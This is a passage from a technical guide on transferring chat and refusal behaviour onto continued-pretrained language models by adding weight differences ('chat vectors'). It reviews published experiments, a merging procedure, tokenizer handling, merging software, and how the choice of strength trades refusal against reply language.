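Further pretraining can also move a model too far from its ancestor for adding the difference to work well. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, tested this on five published checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B (copies of the weights saved during pretraining). Three came from the first stage of pretraining, on general web text, and two from a shorter second stage with more mathematics and science. The researchers fine-tuned each checkpoint on 220,000 mathematics examples, computed the resulting change in weights, and added it to the other checkpoints.

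Each later checkpoint is an earlier one after more pretraining, so the experiment has the same structure as the chat vector method, with mathematics training in place of chat training. The table shows results for the last checkpoint, which scored 65.5% on the GSM8K mathematics problems by itself and 75.5% after its own fine-tuning. The formula column adds up the published scores and leaves out the interaction.

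| Checkpoint that supplied the difference | Formula (%) | Observed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First stage, 300,000 steps | 97.4 | 19.6 |
| First stage, 600,000 steps | 96.8 | 17.3 |
| First stage, 929,000 steps (its end) | 101.5 | 70.3 |
| Second stage, 6,000 steps | 76.7 | 77.1 |

Adding the difference from the nearest checkpoint worked better than fine-tuning the last checkpoint directly, and the formula's prediction was accurate to within half a point. The difference from the end of the first stage recovered about half of the gain from direct fine-tuning. The two earliest differences ruined the model, although all five checkpoints came from the same training run.

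Lin and colleagues conclude from the transfer scores that the method works best when the two models are linearly connected, but they do not measure the loss along the line between checkpoints. The distance between checkpoints may not fully explain the scores. Fine-tuning an early checkpoint that solves 13% of the problems has to add many abilities that the last checkpoint already has, so the resulting weight difference is large and partly redundant. The experiment can't separate these two causes, but under either one, the method should work less well when continued pretraining has changed a model a great deal.

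Instruction following transferred better than mathematics to a more distant checkpoint. The researchers also subtracted the final OLMo 2 7B base model's weights from those of the released chat version and added the difference to the checkpoint from the end of the first stage. The IFEval score rose from 15.7% to 68.3%, against 75.6% for the released chat model, but the GSM8K score rose only from 24.4% to 40.2%, against 85.3%. They also added the difference to a checkpoint so early that it scored no better than guessing (25%) on MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge. Its instruction following barely improved, and its MMLU score fell to 1.4%. So a chat vector can elicit abilities the model has already gained in pretraining, but it can't supply missing ones.

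The hundreds of thousands of steps on web text in this experiment amount to far more training than the few billion tokens typical of continued pretraining, so the result should not alarm most teams. The end of the first stage is more relevant to them, and adding the weight difference still helped there, though less than direct fine-tuning.

### How far the ParamΔ results support adding

Cao and colleagues, who call the chat vector ParamΔ, offer two kinds of evidence that the effects of weight changes add. The first is geometric. They measured the cosine similarity between weight differences, which is 1 when two differences point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite:

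$$\cos(\delta,\tau)=\frac{\delta^\top\tau}{\lVert\delta\rVert\,\lVert\tau\rVert}$$

Meta and DeepSeek each trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model further, Meta for chat and DeepSeek to imitate its reasoning model, R1. The two resulting weight differences had a cosine near zero. Differences from unrelated training data were generally close to orthogonal. Cao and colleagues take this as a sign that separate kinds of knowledge occupy separate directions in weight space.

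Two changes can interact even when their cosine is zero. In the two-weight network above, one change affects only $a$ and the other only $b$, so their cosine is exactly zero, yet they interact. The interaction is $\delta^\top H\tau$, while the cosine involves only $\delta^\top\tau$. A zero cosine would imply zero interaction if $H$ had the same curvature in every direction and no links between weights, but this is not true of a neural network. A cosine near zero is also what chance would produce, since two random vectors with 8 billion entries have a typical cosine of about 0.00001. Cao and colleagues compared only differences that came from post-training. They never measured the cosine between a continued pretraining change and a chat vector, which a team using the method would need.

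The second kind of evidence is a direct test of the formula. For each benchmark, they predicted the new model's score by adding the updated base model's score to the old chat model's and subtracting the old base model's. For each of two model sizes, the predictions explained over 99% of the variance in more than 500 observed scores, with a slope of 0.98. They interpret this as nearly complete transfer.

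That figure makes the fit look better than it is, because it pools benchmarks with very different score levels. If the scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, a formula that explains 99% of the variance can still have a typical error of 2.5 points, and individual errors can be much larger. The next table applies the formula to their main experiment, which added the Llama 3 chat vector to the Llama 3.1 base model. MATH contains competition problems, and API-Bank tests the use of software tools.

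| Size and benchmark | Llama 3 base | Llama 3 chat | Llama 3.1 base | Formula | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, IFEval | 40.0 | 66.2 | 32.3 | 58.5 | 72.3 |
| 8B, MMLU | 61.6 | 68.5 | 66.0 | 72.9 | 68.6 |
| 8B, MATH | 10.4 | 27.6 | 11.3 | 28.5 | 28.9 |
| 70B, IFEval | 66.9 | 81.5 | 66.2 | 80.8 | 83.9 |
| 70B, MMLU | 78.8 | 82.0 | 78.5 | 81.7 | 81.7 |
| 70B, MATH | 27.5 | 50.0 | 16.2 | 38.7 | 49.8 |
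| 70B, API-Bank | 37.9 | 85.2 | 13.3 | 60.6 | 82.9 |

On the eleven benchmarks in this experiment that have all the scores the formula needs, its average error is 4.0 points for the smaller model and 5.8 for the larger. The cruder assumption that the new model will match the old chat model gives smaller average errors of 2.0 and 1.2 points.

The base models' scores explain much of this. The 70B Llama 3 base model scored 4.4% on GSM8K, while the 8B version scored 50.3%. The larger model can surely do grade-school arithmetic, so it was probably failing to present its answers in the expected format. Such failures distort the formula's predictions. Lin and colleagues repeated the same transfer at 8B with a different test setup, in which the two base models scored almost the same. The formula's error was then at most 2.3 points on five of six benchmarks. On the sixth, IFEval, it predicted 78.5%,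 and the observed score was 83.3%.

The experiment therefore shows convincingly that Llama 3's chat behaviour transferred to Llama 3.1. It is weaker evidence that the effects of the two changes add, because the two base models perform so similarly on these tests that the second change had little to contribute. The experiment with continued pretraining on new facts, covered in the section on instruction following, tests this more directly.

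The new 70B model reached about 95% of the average performance of Llama 3.1's own chat model. At 8B, it matched that model on IFEval (72.3 against 71.5) but scored far lower on MATH (28.9 against 49.7) and API-Bank (51.9 against 82.1), where the old chat model was also weak. Adding a vector from an older chat model transfers that model's weaknesses as well as its strengths.

### Transfers between versions, and whether the versions are related

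Jindal and colleagues exchanged vectors between versions of Llama with 8 billion weights and between versions of Qwen with 1.5 billion. The table gives IFEval scores on the instruction-level loose measure.

| Model receiving the vector | Vector from | Base alone (%) | Its own chat version (%) | Formula (%) | Observed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 | 19.06 | 53.36 | 58.27 | 57.19 |
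| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3 | 15.59 | 54.80 | 49.89 | 48.32 |
| Qwen 2 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 | 25.84 | 29.02 | 36.78 | 27.22 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2 | 28.15 | 39.09 | 31.33 | 26.50 |

Both Llama transfers worked, and the formula came within 2 points each time. Llama 3 did better with the newer version's vector than with its own chat training. The Qwen transfers achieved almost nothing. The Qwen 2.5 vector raised its own base model's score by 11 points but Qwen 2's by only 1.4. Adding the Qwen 2 vector to the Qwen 2.5 base model lowered its score, although the strictest IFEval measure rose from 17.65% to 18.85%.

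Jindal and colleagues describe the method as portable between models with the same ancestor, but they did not test whether Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 have one. They note that Meta pretrained Llama 3.1 on more and better data, which would be true whether Meta continued from the Llama 3 weights or started again. The best clue is a result from Cao and colleagues, who found that the chat differences of the two versions point in notably similar directions. They attribute this to shared chat training data, but shared data alone would not be enough. Two separately initialised models would have different unit orders, so the same chat training would change different weights, and the cosine between their chat differences would be close to zero. The similarity suggests that the versions share an ancestor.

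Other transfers between these two versions fit the same explanation. Lin and colleagues took the weight difference between Llama 3.1 8B and Tülu 3, a chat model built from it, and added that difference to the Llama 3 base model. The IFEval score rose from 34.5% to 82.4%, slightly above Tülu 3's own 81.5%. They also fine-tuned the Llama 3 chat model separately on instructions in three languages and added each resulting difference to the Llama 3.1 chat model. Scores on a multilingual knowledge test rose from 27.7% to 43.2% in Turkish and from 27.6% to 32.3% in Malagasy. In Sinhala the score fell from 33.0% to 32.3%, but the Llama 3.1 chat model had already scored higher than the fine-tuned Llama 3 model in that language.

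It is not known whether Qwen 2 and Qwen 2.5 share an ancestor. Separate pretraining would explain the failed transfers, but the models' small size might also explain them. Qwen 2's vector also improved its own base model by only 3 points, so there was little gain to transfer.

A model's name doesn't reliably show which model it was trained from. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares models by their wrong answers to questions about obscure facts. Models that share weights give the same wrong answer on 30% to 55% of the questions they both get wrong, while separately trained models almost never do. By this test, some pairs with the same version-family name are no more alike than models from different companies. The test needs only the models' answers, but it can mislead. Llama 3.1 70B appeared related to several models from other companies, most likely because many developers had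 used it to generate training data.

A team that has the weights can check more directly. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) compares the distributions of attention weights and finds nearly identical curves for Llama 3.1 70B and a chat model that Nvidia fine-tuned from it. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) reports that coarse summaries of weights often fail to tell models apart, and combines two finer properties of each weight matrix, its singular values and the directions they belong to. For the chat vector, an even simpler check is to compute the cosine between each weight matrix in the donor base model and the matching matrix in the adapted model. It should be close to 1 if the adapted model descends from the donor base model and close to 0 if the two are unrelated.

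### Measurements to take before adding

The team already has the three models needed to compute $\delta$ and $\tau$. It should make three comparisons for each weight matrix, because an average over the whole model would hide a layer that has changed much more than the rest. Cao and colleagues found that chat training consistently changes the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, more than the attention layers, which combine information between tokens. A whole-model average would mostly describe the feed-forward layers.

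1. The relative size of the adaptation, $\lVert\delta\rVert/\lVert\theta\rVert$. Two unrelated matrices of equal length are about at right angles, which makes this ratio about 1.4. A value anywhere near that means the team has probably chosen the wrong base model. Smaller values that vary sharply between layers show where continued pretraining has moved the model furthest.
2. The relative size of the chat vector, $\lVert\tau\rVert/\lVert\theta\rVert$. The limit on the interaction depends on the product of the two sizes, so layers in which both are large deserve the most suspicion.
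3. The cosine between $\delta$ and $\tau$. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, chance would typically produce about 0.0002 in either direction. A clearly negative value means that continued pretraining pushed the weights against the chat training, so that the sum partly cancels both. A clearly positive one suggests that the two overlap.

The formula can predict far too high a score when the two kinds of training overlap. Jindal and colleagues added Llama 3's chat vector to DocChat, which its developer had fine-tuned from the Llama 3 base model to answer questions about documents. This raised DocChat's IFEval score from 38.25% to 49.64%, which is below the score of Llama 3's own chat model and far below the 72.55% that the formula predicts. The prediction was probably too high because DocChat's fine-tuning and Llama 3's chat training had taught some of the same behaviour. The paper reports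 no cosine for this pair, so it is unknown whether the cosine would have indicated the problem.

None of these studies gives a threshold for any of the three numbers, and a cosine near zero leaves the interaction unknown. The team can estimate the interaction itself from two gradients. The approximation at the start of this section implies that the gradient of $f$ at the chat model minus the gradient at the base model is roughly $H\tau$, so

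$$\delta^\top H\tau\approx\delta^\top\big(\nabla f(\theta+\tau)-\nabla f(\theta)\big)$$

Here $f$ can be the log-probability of suitable refusals to a set of harmful prompts in the new language. A strongly negative result would be a reason to expect the chat vector to restore less refusal than the original chat model's behaviour suggests.

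## Computing and adding the difference, step by step

The arithmetic takes a few lines of code. Most of the work is making three sets of weights match and giving the new model the right tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), chat template and stop tokens, which mark where an answer ends.

### One weight, two routes

If a weight is again 0.50 in the base model and 0.53 in the chat model, the chat vector's entry is 0.03. If the same weight is 0.44 in the adapted model, adding the full entry gives 0.47, and adding it at a strength of 0.5 gives 0.44 + 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.455.

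The team can also start from the chat model. Continued pretraining changed the weight by 0.44 − 0.50 = −0.06, and adding that to the chat model's 0.53 again gives 0.47. This method suits a team that did its continued pretraining with low-rank adaptation, because the adapter, a small file of added matrices, already contains the change. Loading the adapter onto the chat model has the same effect as merging it into the base model and adding the whole chat vector. This method works only at strength 1, because the chat model contains the full chat vector.

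### The procedure

A language model's embedding matrix and output layer each have one row per token. The embedding matrix turns each input token into a list of numbers, and the output layer turns the model's final state into a score for each possible next token. The pseudocode handles these two matrices separately from the other weights because continued pretraining often adds tokens, which adds rows to both.

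```
inputs:  base, chat      # the donor pair, not quantised
         adapted         # base after continued pretraining, adapters merged in
         s               # strength; 1 adds the whole chat vector

add to adapted's tokenizer any chat marker that it lacks, with a zero row

for each tensor name in adapted:
    if base or chat has no tensor of that name: stop and report it
    A, B, C = load(adapted), load(base), load(chat)   # as 32-bit numbers

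    if the tensor is the embedding matrix or the output layer:
        for each token t in adapted's tokenizer:
            if base and chat both have t:
                A[t] = A[t] + s * (C[t] - B[t])
            else if only chat has t, and t is a chat marker:
                A[t] = C[t]
            # tokens that only adapted has keep their rows
    else:
        if the three shapes differ: stop and report it
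        A = A + s * (C - B)

    save A, rounded once to the final number format

copy the chat template and stop tokens from chat
run the smoke test
```

The first step is to check that the donor base model is the one the adaptation started from. The training log or configuration file should list the exact release, and the cosine comparison from the previous section can confirm it. The variant within a model family matters too. In *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights*, Qin, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026) added chat vectors to diffusion language models, which produce text by repeatedly filling in masked tokens. They used the Qwen2.5-7B pair for Dream-7B, which its developers had converted from Qwen2.5-7B, and the programming pair for Dream-Coder and DiffuCoder, which came from the programming version of Qwen2.5.

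The next step is to check the tensor names and shapes. If the code skips names it can't find instead of stopping, it may add the chat vector to only part of the model without warning, so the team should count the tensors that changed.

Many developers publish weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps between two and three significant digits. Between 0.25 and 0.5, bfloat16 values are about 0.002 apart. If chat training moved a weight by one such step and the team uses a strength of 0.5, the exact result falls halfway between two values, and saving it rounds the change up to a full step or down to nothing. The effect on the whole model is probably small, but rounding after every operation adds avoidable error. The team should do the subtraction and addition in 32-bit numbers and round once, when saving.

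The new model then needs the chat model's template and stop tokens, but it must keep the adapted model's tokenizer if that has new tokens. Llama 3's chat version ends each answer with an end-of-turn marker, which differs from the marker its base version uses to end a document. If the settings list only the base model's marker, the software may not stop after the answer, and the model may go on to write the user's next message.

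The smoke test checks only for gross errors. It can start with two tests of the arithmetic. Adding the chat vector to the donor base model should reproduce the chat model's weights (0.50 + 0.03 = 0.53), and adding it to the adapted model at strength 0 should leave that model unchanged. The team can then run a dozen prompts with the chat template, always taking the most probable next token to make the results repeatable. Useful prompts include a plain question and a harmful request in each language, and a conversation of several turns. In one such conversation, Huang and colleagues asked models to remember the phrase "lightning bolt" and recall it later. The model with the chat vector did so, but a version of Llama 2-chat that they had pretrained further and fine-tuned forgot the instruction.

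### When the adapted model has new tokens

Teams enlarge the vocabulary because the original one breaks text in many languages into tiny pieces. In the study that introduced ElChat, Yamaguchi and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 needed 3.48 times as many steps to process a text in Amharic with its own vocabulary as with an enlarged one. They trained a second tokenizer on text in the new language and added its 10,000 most frequent tokens that the model lacked. The adapted models generated text in the new languages two to six times as fast as the original chat model, and adding a chat vector did not slow them down much.

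In an example from Stanford NLP's *Initializing New Word Embeddings for Pretrained Language Models*, a user adds "Frodo" to a tokenizer, but the model has no row for the new token until the user enlarges the embedding matrix. Developers often initialize the new row as the average of the rows for the pieces into which the old tokenizer split the word. Yamaguchi and colleagues did this, and so did *Vocabulary Customization for Efficient Domain-Specific LLM Deployment* (2025) for a model adapted to online shopping. Continued pretraining then adjusts the row.

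The donor models have no embedding rows for tokens added to the adapted model's vocabulary. If the donor embedding matrix has 128,256 rows and the adapted one has 138,256, the weight difference has no entries for the last 10,000 rows. Code that doesn't handle this mismatch either stops with an error or, worse, truncates the adapted matrix to fit.

The simplest remedy is to leave both matrices out of the addition. Huang and colleagues did this with Breeze-7B, which MediaTek made by further pretraining Mistral 7B on Traditional Chinese. The two models' vocabularies differed in size. They added the chat vector from Mistral's instruction-tuned model at a strength of 0.5, and the resulting model outscored MediaTek's own chat version. A model can therefore converse without the chat version's changes to these two matrices, but it is unclear whether omitting them made the model worse, because Huang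 and colleagues reported no version with the shared rows added.

The effect of omitting the output layer probably depends on the model family. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) compared the output layers of base and chat models by the tokens their main directions favour. Chat training left this structure almost unchanged in Gemma 2 2B, Google's small open model. It changed the structure substantially in Qwen2.5 1.5B, where several directions switched from favouring brackets and punctuation to favouring words in Turkish, Korean and English. Omitting the output layer would therefore lose almost nothing for Gemma but might lose something for Qwen.

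The pseudocode uses the other remedy, adding the difference for shared tokens and leaving the new rows unchanged. The code should match rows by token text, not position, because two tokenizers may number the same token differently. The new tokens still receive nothing from chat training. Much of a prompt in Amharic would consist of these tokens, so the instruction following and refusal that the chat vector adds must work on inputs the chat model was never trained on. This is one reason to test refusal separately in the new language.

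The markers of the chat template need care under either remedy. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that the base version of Qwen3 1.7B produced gibberish when given chat-formatted prompts, and attributes this to the base model's inability to interpret the markers. When Yamaguchi and colleagues stopped copying the marker rows from the original chat model in ElChat, using Llama 3.1 8B, the average IFEval score fell from 47% to 39% and the GSM8K score from 58% to 37%. These figures don't carry over directly, because ElChat starts from a chat model, but an adapted base model has had no chat training, so its marker rows should need replacing at least as much. A team that leaves out the two matrices should therefore still copy the marker rows from the chat model.

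### Special cases

Some models reuse the embedding matrix as the output layer. These embeddings are called tied, and the tutorial *LM head & weight tying* gives Qwen3.5 as an example. The code must change a tied matrix only once, because a loop that processes it under both names would add the chat vector twice. Leaving the output layer out of the addition also leaves out the embedding matrix, and copying a marker's row changes both how the model processes the marker as input and how likely it is to output the marker. If enlarging the vocabulary separated the two matrices, the team should add the same difference to both.

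A mixture-of-experts model replaces each feed-forward layer with several alternatives, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to a few of them. The subtraction works as before if the files list the experts in the same order. But continued pretraining can change the router, so that a token goes to different experts than the ones chat training adjusted for it. Huang et al. and Jindal et al. tested only dense models, which have no experts, so the method needs more checking before use on mixture-of-experts models.

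The three-model calculation needs full weights, so an adapter must first be merged into the model it was trained on. This includes any community chat model published as an adapter. If the team also trained the embedding matrix, the adapter file usually holds a complete copy of it. Loading that file onto the chat model replaces the chat model's own embedding matrix, which has the same effect as leaving the matrix out of the chat vector.

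The team should subtract and add the full-precision weights, and quantise only the finished model. Quantised models store each weight in fewer bits, often four, to save memory, and the rounding can distort small differences between weights. Suppose the weights in a block can take only 16 evenly spaced values from −1 to 1, which are 0.133 apart. A base weight of 0.50 and a chat weight of 0.53 both round to 0.467, so the chat vector's entry becomes 0 instead of 0.03. If the chat weight were 0.54, it would round to 0.6, and the entry would be 0.133 instead of 0.04.

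### Choosing the donor pair

A team adapting a popular model has more than one possible donor, since other groups also train chat models from the same base. Huang and colleagues separately added vectors from Llama 2-chat and two community chat models, Xwin and Tulu 2, to their Traditional Chinese Llama 2. On the Vicuna benchmark, the new models scored 7.03 with Llama 2-chat as the donor, 7.28 with Xwin and 6.85 with Tulu 2. With 80 questions and one automatic grader, these scores are too close to rank the donors. They report unsafe rates only for the Llama 2-chat vector, so we don't know from these results how the other two affect refusal.

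The best donor can also depend on the task. Jindal and colleagues separately added the Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 vectors to DocChat, a document-answering model built on Llama 3. The Llama 3.1 vector gave a score 7 points higher on IFEval, but the Llama 3 vector did better on GSM8K, with 78.5% against 74.5%.

A chat vector carries over the donor model's weaknesses, so one computed from a community model trained for helpfulness with few refusals will transfer little refusal behavior. Before using a donor, the team should test it on the team's own harmful prompts, in English and in the new language.

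The new model draws on three sets of weights, so it is safest to assume that all three licences apply to it. Meta's Llama 3 licence, for example, requires the names of derived models to begin with "Llama 3", as in rinna's Llama 3 Youko. A community model may come with its own restrictions. If its developer trained it on the outputs of another company's model, that company's terms can also limit commercial use.

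If no donor has the same architecture, a team can transfer chat behaviour through text instead. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* generates training examples by favouring tokens to which a chat model gives a higher probability than its base model does. To a first approximation, the preference for a token is the inner product of the chat vector with the gradient of that token's log-probability. Training on the generated text therefore passes on part of the chat vector's effect to a model of any size or design, but it requires a round of fine-tuning.

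### What it costs

For a model with 8 billion weights, each of the three sets takes 16 gigabytes in a 16-bit format. At one gigabyte per second, reading all three from disk takes 48 seconds and writing the result takes 16 seconds. Holding all three in memory as 32-bit numbers would take 96 gigabytes, but the code needs only one tensor from each at a time. The largest tensor in Llama 3 8B is the embedding matrix, at about 2.1 gigabytes, so the code can run in roughly 7 gigabytes of working memory without a graphics processor.

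Jindal and colleagues estimate the computation needed for instruction tuning and for continued pretraining, and others have since repeated their estimate in a misleading form. They count 6 operations per weight for each token of training. They assume instruction tuning on 25 million examples of 8,192 tokens each, or 204.8 billion tokens, and continued pretraining on 100 million tokens, with five passes over the data in both cases. Instruction tuning therefore takes 2,048 times as many operations. On the Nvidia A100 processor that they list, running at its full rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second, instruction tuning would take about five years and continued pretraining about 21 hours.

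The ratio therefore compares two kinds of training and leaves out the compute for the addition. By the same count, training an 8-billion-weight model on one token takes 48 billion operations. The subtraction and addition together take 16 billion, a third as many. Making and adding the chat vector thus takes very little compute. The continued pretraining beforehand takes much more, but a team needs it whichever method it chooses.

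The estimate for instruction tuning is also high. It assumes that every example is 8,192 tokens long, the most Llama 3 accepts, though most instructions and answers are much shorter. At 500 tokens per example, the ratio would be 125. The paper elsewhere puts the number of Llama 3's hand-annotated examples at 10 million, not 25 million. Few teams adapting a model would attempt training on Meta's scale. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned on about 80,000 prompt-and-answer pairs for three passes. If the pairs averaged 500 tokens, that was 120 million tokens, about 4% of the 3.1 billion in their continued pretraining. A team working at that scale would mainly save on data and preference training, and only modestly on computing.

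### Software

The most widely applicable tool is Arcee AI's *mergekit*, an open-source program that reads a short configuration file. The Arcee AI package loads tensors only when it needs them, and it runs on an ordinary processor or on a graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory. Its method called task arithmetic adds up weight differences from a common base, which is the chat vector sum with the adaptation change as one difference and the chat vector as the other:

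```yaml
merge_method: task_arithmetic
base_model: path/to/donor-base
models:
  - model: path/to/adapted
    parameters:
      weight: 1.0
  - model: path/to/donor-chat
    parameters:
      weight: 1.0        # the strength
dtype: float32
tokenizer:
  source: union          # keep tokens from all three models
chat_template: llama3    # the chat model's own template
```

If only one model has a token, the program copies that model's row to the other models before merging. For a new Chinese token, the three rows are then identical, so both differences are zero and the merge leaves the adapted model's row unchanged, as it should. A marker that exists only in the chat model likewise keeps the chat model's row.

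The rule gives a bad result when the adapted and chat models both have a token that the base model lacks. It assigns the base model the average of the other two models' rows for that token, so adding the chat vector at full strength produces that same average. If a team had added a chat marker to its tokenizer without training on it, the result would be halfway between a trained row and an untrained one. An entry under `tokens` in the configuration file can force every model to use the chat model's row.

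Kamali's *Instruction Residuals* (2025), a small Python package, does only the chat vector calculation. It computes the difference in 32-bit numbers and saves it as a reusable file, with a record of which models it came from. In its example, the user pretrains a 4-bit copy of the base model and saves a merged 16-bit version before adding the difference.

By default, the package resizes the adapted model to the donor's tokenizer when it adds the difference, which would cut off any tokens a team had added to the vocabulary. If the team turns this setting off, the package stops with an error when the shapes differ, so the team would have to add the shared rows with its own code. Kamali also describes the method as about 2,000 times more compute-efficient than full instruction tuning, which repeats the estimate from Jindal and colleagues without stating its assumptions.

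### Symptoms and likely causes

Most of the causes below follow from how the procedure works. Published tests document only a few of them.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The software stops with a shape mismatch | The adapted model has more tokens than the donor pair | Add only the shared rows, or leave out both token matrices |
| Gibberish with and without the chat template | Wrong donor base model, or a tokenizer that doesn't match the weights | The cosine between base and adapted weights; the tokenizer files |
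| Gibberish only with the chat template | Untrained marker rows, as in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, or another family's template | Copy the marker rows and the template from the chat model |
| Fluent text that continues the question instead of answering | The code skipped most tensors, or the prompt lacked the template | Count the changed tensors; print the prompt as the model receives it |
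| A good answer, then an invented user message | Missing end-of-turn stop token | The stop tokens in the generation settings |
| English is fine but the new language is garbled | The software removed or reordered the new rows | The number of rows, and a few rows compared with the adapted model |
| Odd word choice although every shape matches | Tied embeddings received the vector twice | Compare the embedding matrix with a hand calculation |
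| The donor base plus the vector differs from the chat model | Quantised files or a mismatched donor pair | Download the full weights of both donors again |
| Replies in English to prompts in the new language | Often no error in the procedure: Huang and colleagues saw this at full strength | Try a lower strength |

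## Choosing how strongly, and in which layers, to add it

Adding the whole chat vector can make an adapted model reply in English, and lowering the strength can fix that but also make the model lose its refusals. The clearest case is Chinese-LLaMA, a 13-billion-weight model that another group made by pretraining Llama 2 further on Chinese. Huang and colleagues added Meta's chat vector at strengths of 1 and 0.5 to both Chinese-LLaMA and Chinese-Alpaca, which is Chinese-LLaMA after supervised fine-tuning.

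### Chinese-LLaMA at full and half strength

The last column of the table is the average of the unsafe rates in the seven categories of risky prompt.

| Model | Strength | Vicuna score | Vicuna answers in Chinese (%) | Safety answers in Chinese (%) | Unsafe, insult prompts (%) | Unsafe, average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-LLaMA | 1 | 7.07 | 65.0 | 20.9 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| Chinese-LLaMA | 0.5 | 4.61 | 100 | 99.9 | 47.5 | 16.2 |
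| Chinese-Alpaca | none | 7.58 | 100 | 100 | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| Chinese-Alpaca | 0.5 | 7.89 | 100 | 100 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Chinese-Alpaca | 1 | 7.86 | 66.3 | 48.1 | 2.0 | 0.6 |

With the chat vector added at full strength, Chinese-LLaMA gave unsafe answers to only 2.5% of the safety prompts, but about four in five of its answers to those prompts were not in Chinese. The 2.5% rate therefore mostly describes how the model behaves in English. The model also answered the safety prompts in English far more often than it did the ordinary Vicuna questions. Meta probably trained Llama 2-chat to refuse mainly in English, so adding the chat vector would transfer both the refusals and the use of English.

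At half strength the model answered in Chinese but often failed to refuse harmful requests. Almost half of its answers to insult prompts were unsafe, along with 28.5% on unfairness and discrimination and 17% on crime. Its Vicuna score also fell, so it had become less helpful in general. Adding a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) raised that score only to 5.06.

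Neither setting is good enough to release, because a single strength weakens or strengthens refusing and answering in English together. At full strength, at most 21% of the safety answers were both safe and in Chinese, compared with about 84% at half strength. Half strength isn't necessarily the better choice, though, since a harmful answer in Chinese can hurt someone, while an English refusal may confuse a Chinese reader.

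Supervised fine-tuning eased the conflict. Chinese-Alpaca already answered in Chinese and was mostly safe, so the chat vector added only a modest improvement in safety. At half strength, it cut unsafe answers to insult prompts from 10 in 200 to 3, and those to crime prompts from 6 to 1.

Full strength was unusable for Chinese-Alpaca even after fine-tuning, since fewer than half of its safety answers were in Chinese. At full strength, the group's own Traditional Chinese model gave 62.6% of its safety answers in Chinese before fine-tuning and all of them after. A Korean model answered every Vicuna question in Korean at full strength without fine-tuning. A strength that suits one adapted model may therefore be wrong for another, even when the chat vector comes from the same family.

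Huang and colleagues tested only two strengths, so their results don't show how Chinese-LLaMA would behave at 0.7 or 0.8. It might answer in Chinese and still refuse, or it might do both badly. They leave finding the best strength to future research.

### Why Llama 3.1 tolerated a wide range

Cao and colleagues multiplied Llama 3's chat vector by values from 0.5 to 1.5 and added it to the Llama 3.1 base models with 8 and 70 billion weights. Most benchmark scores hardly changed across this range and peaked near 1. They take this as a sign that Meta's chat training had stopped at about the best point for each model.

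The second-order approximation used earlier to explain why addition can work also gives the best strength. Let $f$ be a score, $\delta$ the change from further pretraining and $\tau$ the chat vector. This time, measure the slope $g_c$ and the second derivatives $H$ at the chat model. The score is then highest at

$$s^*\approx 1-\frac{g_c^\top\tau+\delta^\top H\tau}{\tau^\top H\tau}$$

The denominator is negative if the score has a peak. If Meta trained until the score stopped improving, the slope $g_c^\top\tau$ is close to zero. If the two weight changes also interact little, $\delta^\top H\tau$ is small and the best strength is close to 1. Both conditions are plausible for English benchmarks on two closely related versions of Llama.

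Neither condition has to hold for Chinese replies. Meta had no reason to train Llama 2-chat to prefer Chinese, so the probability of a Chinese answer was probably still falling when chat training ended. That would make the slope negative and put the best strength below 1. The probability of a refusal may still have been rising, which would put the best strength for refusals above 1. The best strength can therefore differ between behaviours.

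The two studies also measured different things. Many of Cao and colleagues' benchmarks usually accept a correct number or option letter whatever language surrounds it, and none tests refusal. Huang and colleagues graded open-ended answers and also changed the language, so comparing the studies can't show whether the language or the type of test matters more. For a model that stays in English, the plateau makes 1 a sensible starting value, but it doesn't show whether refusal holds up at other strengths.

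### Averaging two models shrinks the adaptation too

Many teams average the adapted model with the chat model instead of adding a chat vector. This is called linear interpolation. If the chat model's share is $s$, the result is

$$(1-s)(\theta+\delta)+s(\theta+\tau)=\theta+(1-s)\delta+s\tau$$

where $\theta$ is the shared base model. Raising the chat model's share strengthens the chat vector and weakens the adaptation by the same amount. The chat vector method keeps all of $\delta$ at every strength, so the best share in an averaging study is not a recommended strength for addition.

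Lyu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Countering Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Models for Better Instruction Following*, merged Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a clinical model they had made by pretraining Llama 3.1 8B further on hospital notes and medical literature. They varied the two models' shares in steps of 0.1, using both linear interpolation and spherical interpolation, which follows an arc so that the weight vector keeps roughly the same length.

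On IFEval, averaged over its two strict measures, the clinical model scored 22.4% and the instruct model scored 52.5%. Spherical interpolation with a 0.7 share for the instruct model reached 51.7%. On medical multiple-choice tests, the clinical model averaged 69.0% and the instruct model 68.5%, and the best mixture, with a 0.4 share for the instruct model, reached 70.4%. As the instruct model's share rose, the IFEval score improved quickly and then levelled off, while the medical score peaked at shares between 0.4 and 0.6.

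The medical scores are weak evidence of how much of the adaptation survived. They span about two points, and an instruct model with no clinical pretraining scored only half a point below the clinical one. Lyu and colleagues also picked the best mixtures on the same tests they reported, so part of the gain is probably luck.

In a more informative later experiment, Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned the models on five clinical writing tasks, such as summarising radiology reports. The spherical mixture scored highest on all five, and on radiology reports it needed 64 examples to match the clinical model trained on 256. The linear mixture, with a 0.5 share, scored below a clinical model that had first received ordinary instruction tuning. They did not test refusal, and they name clinical safety as future work.

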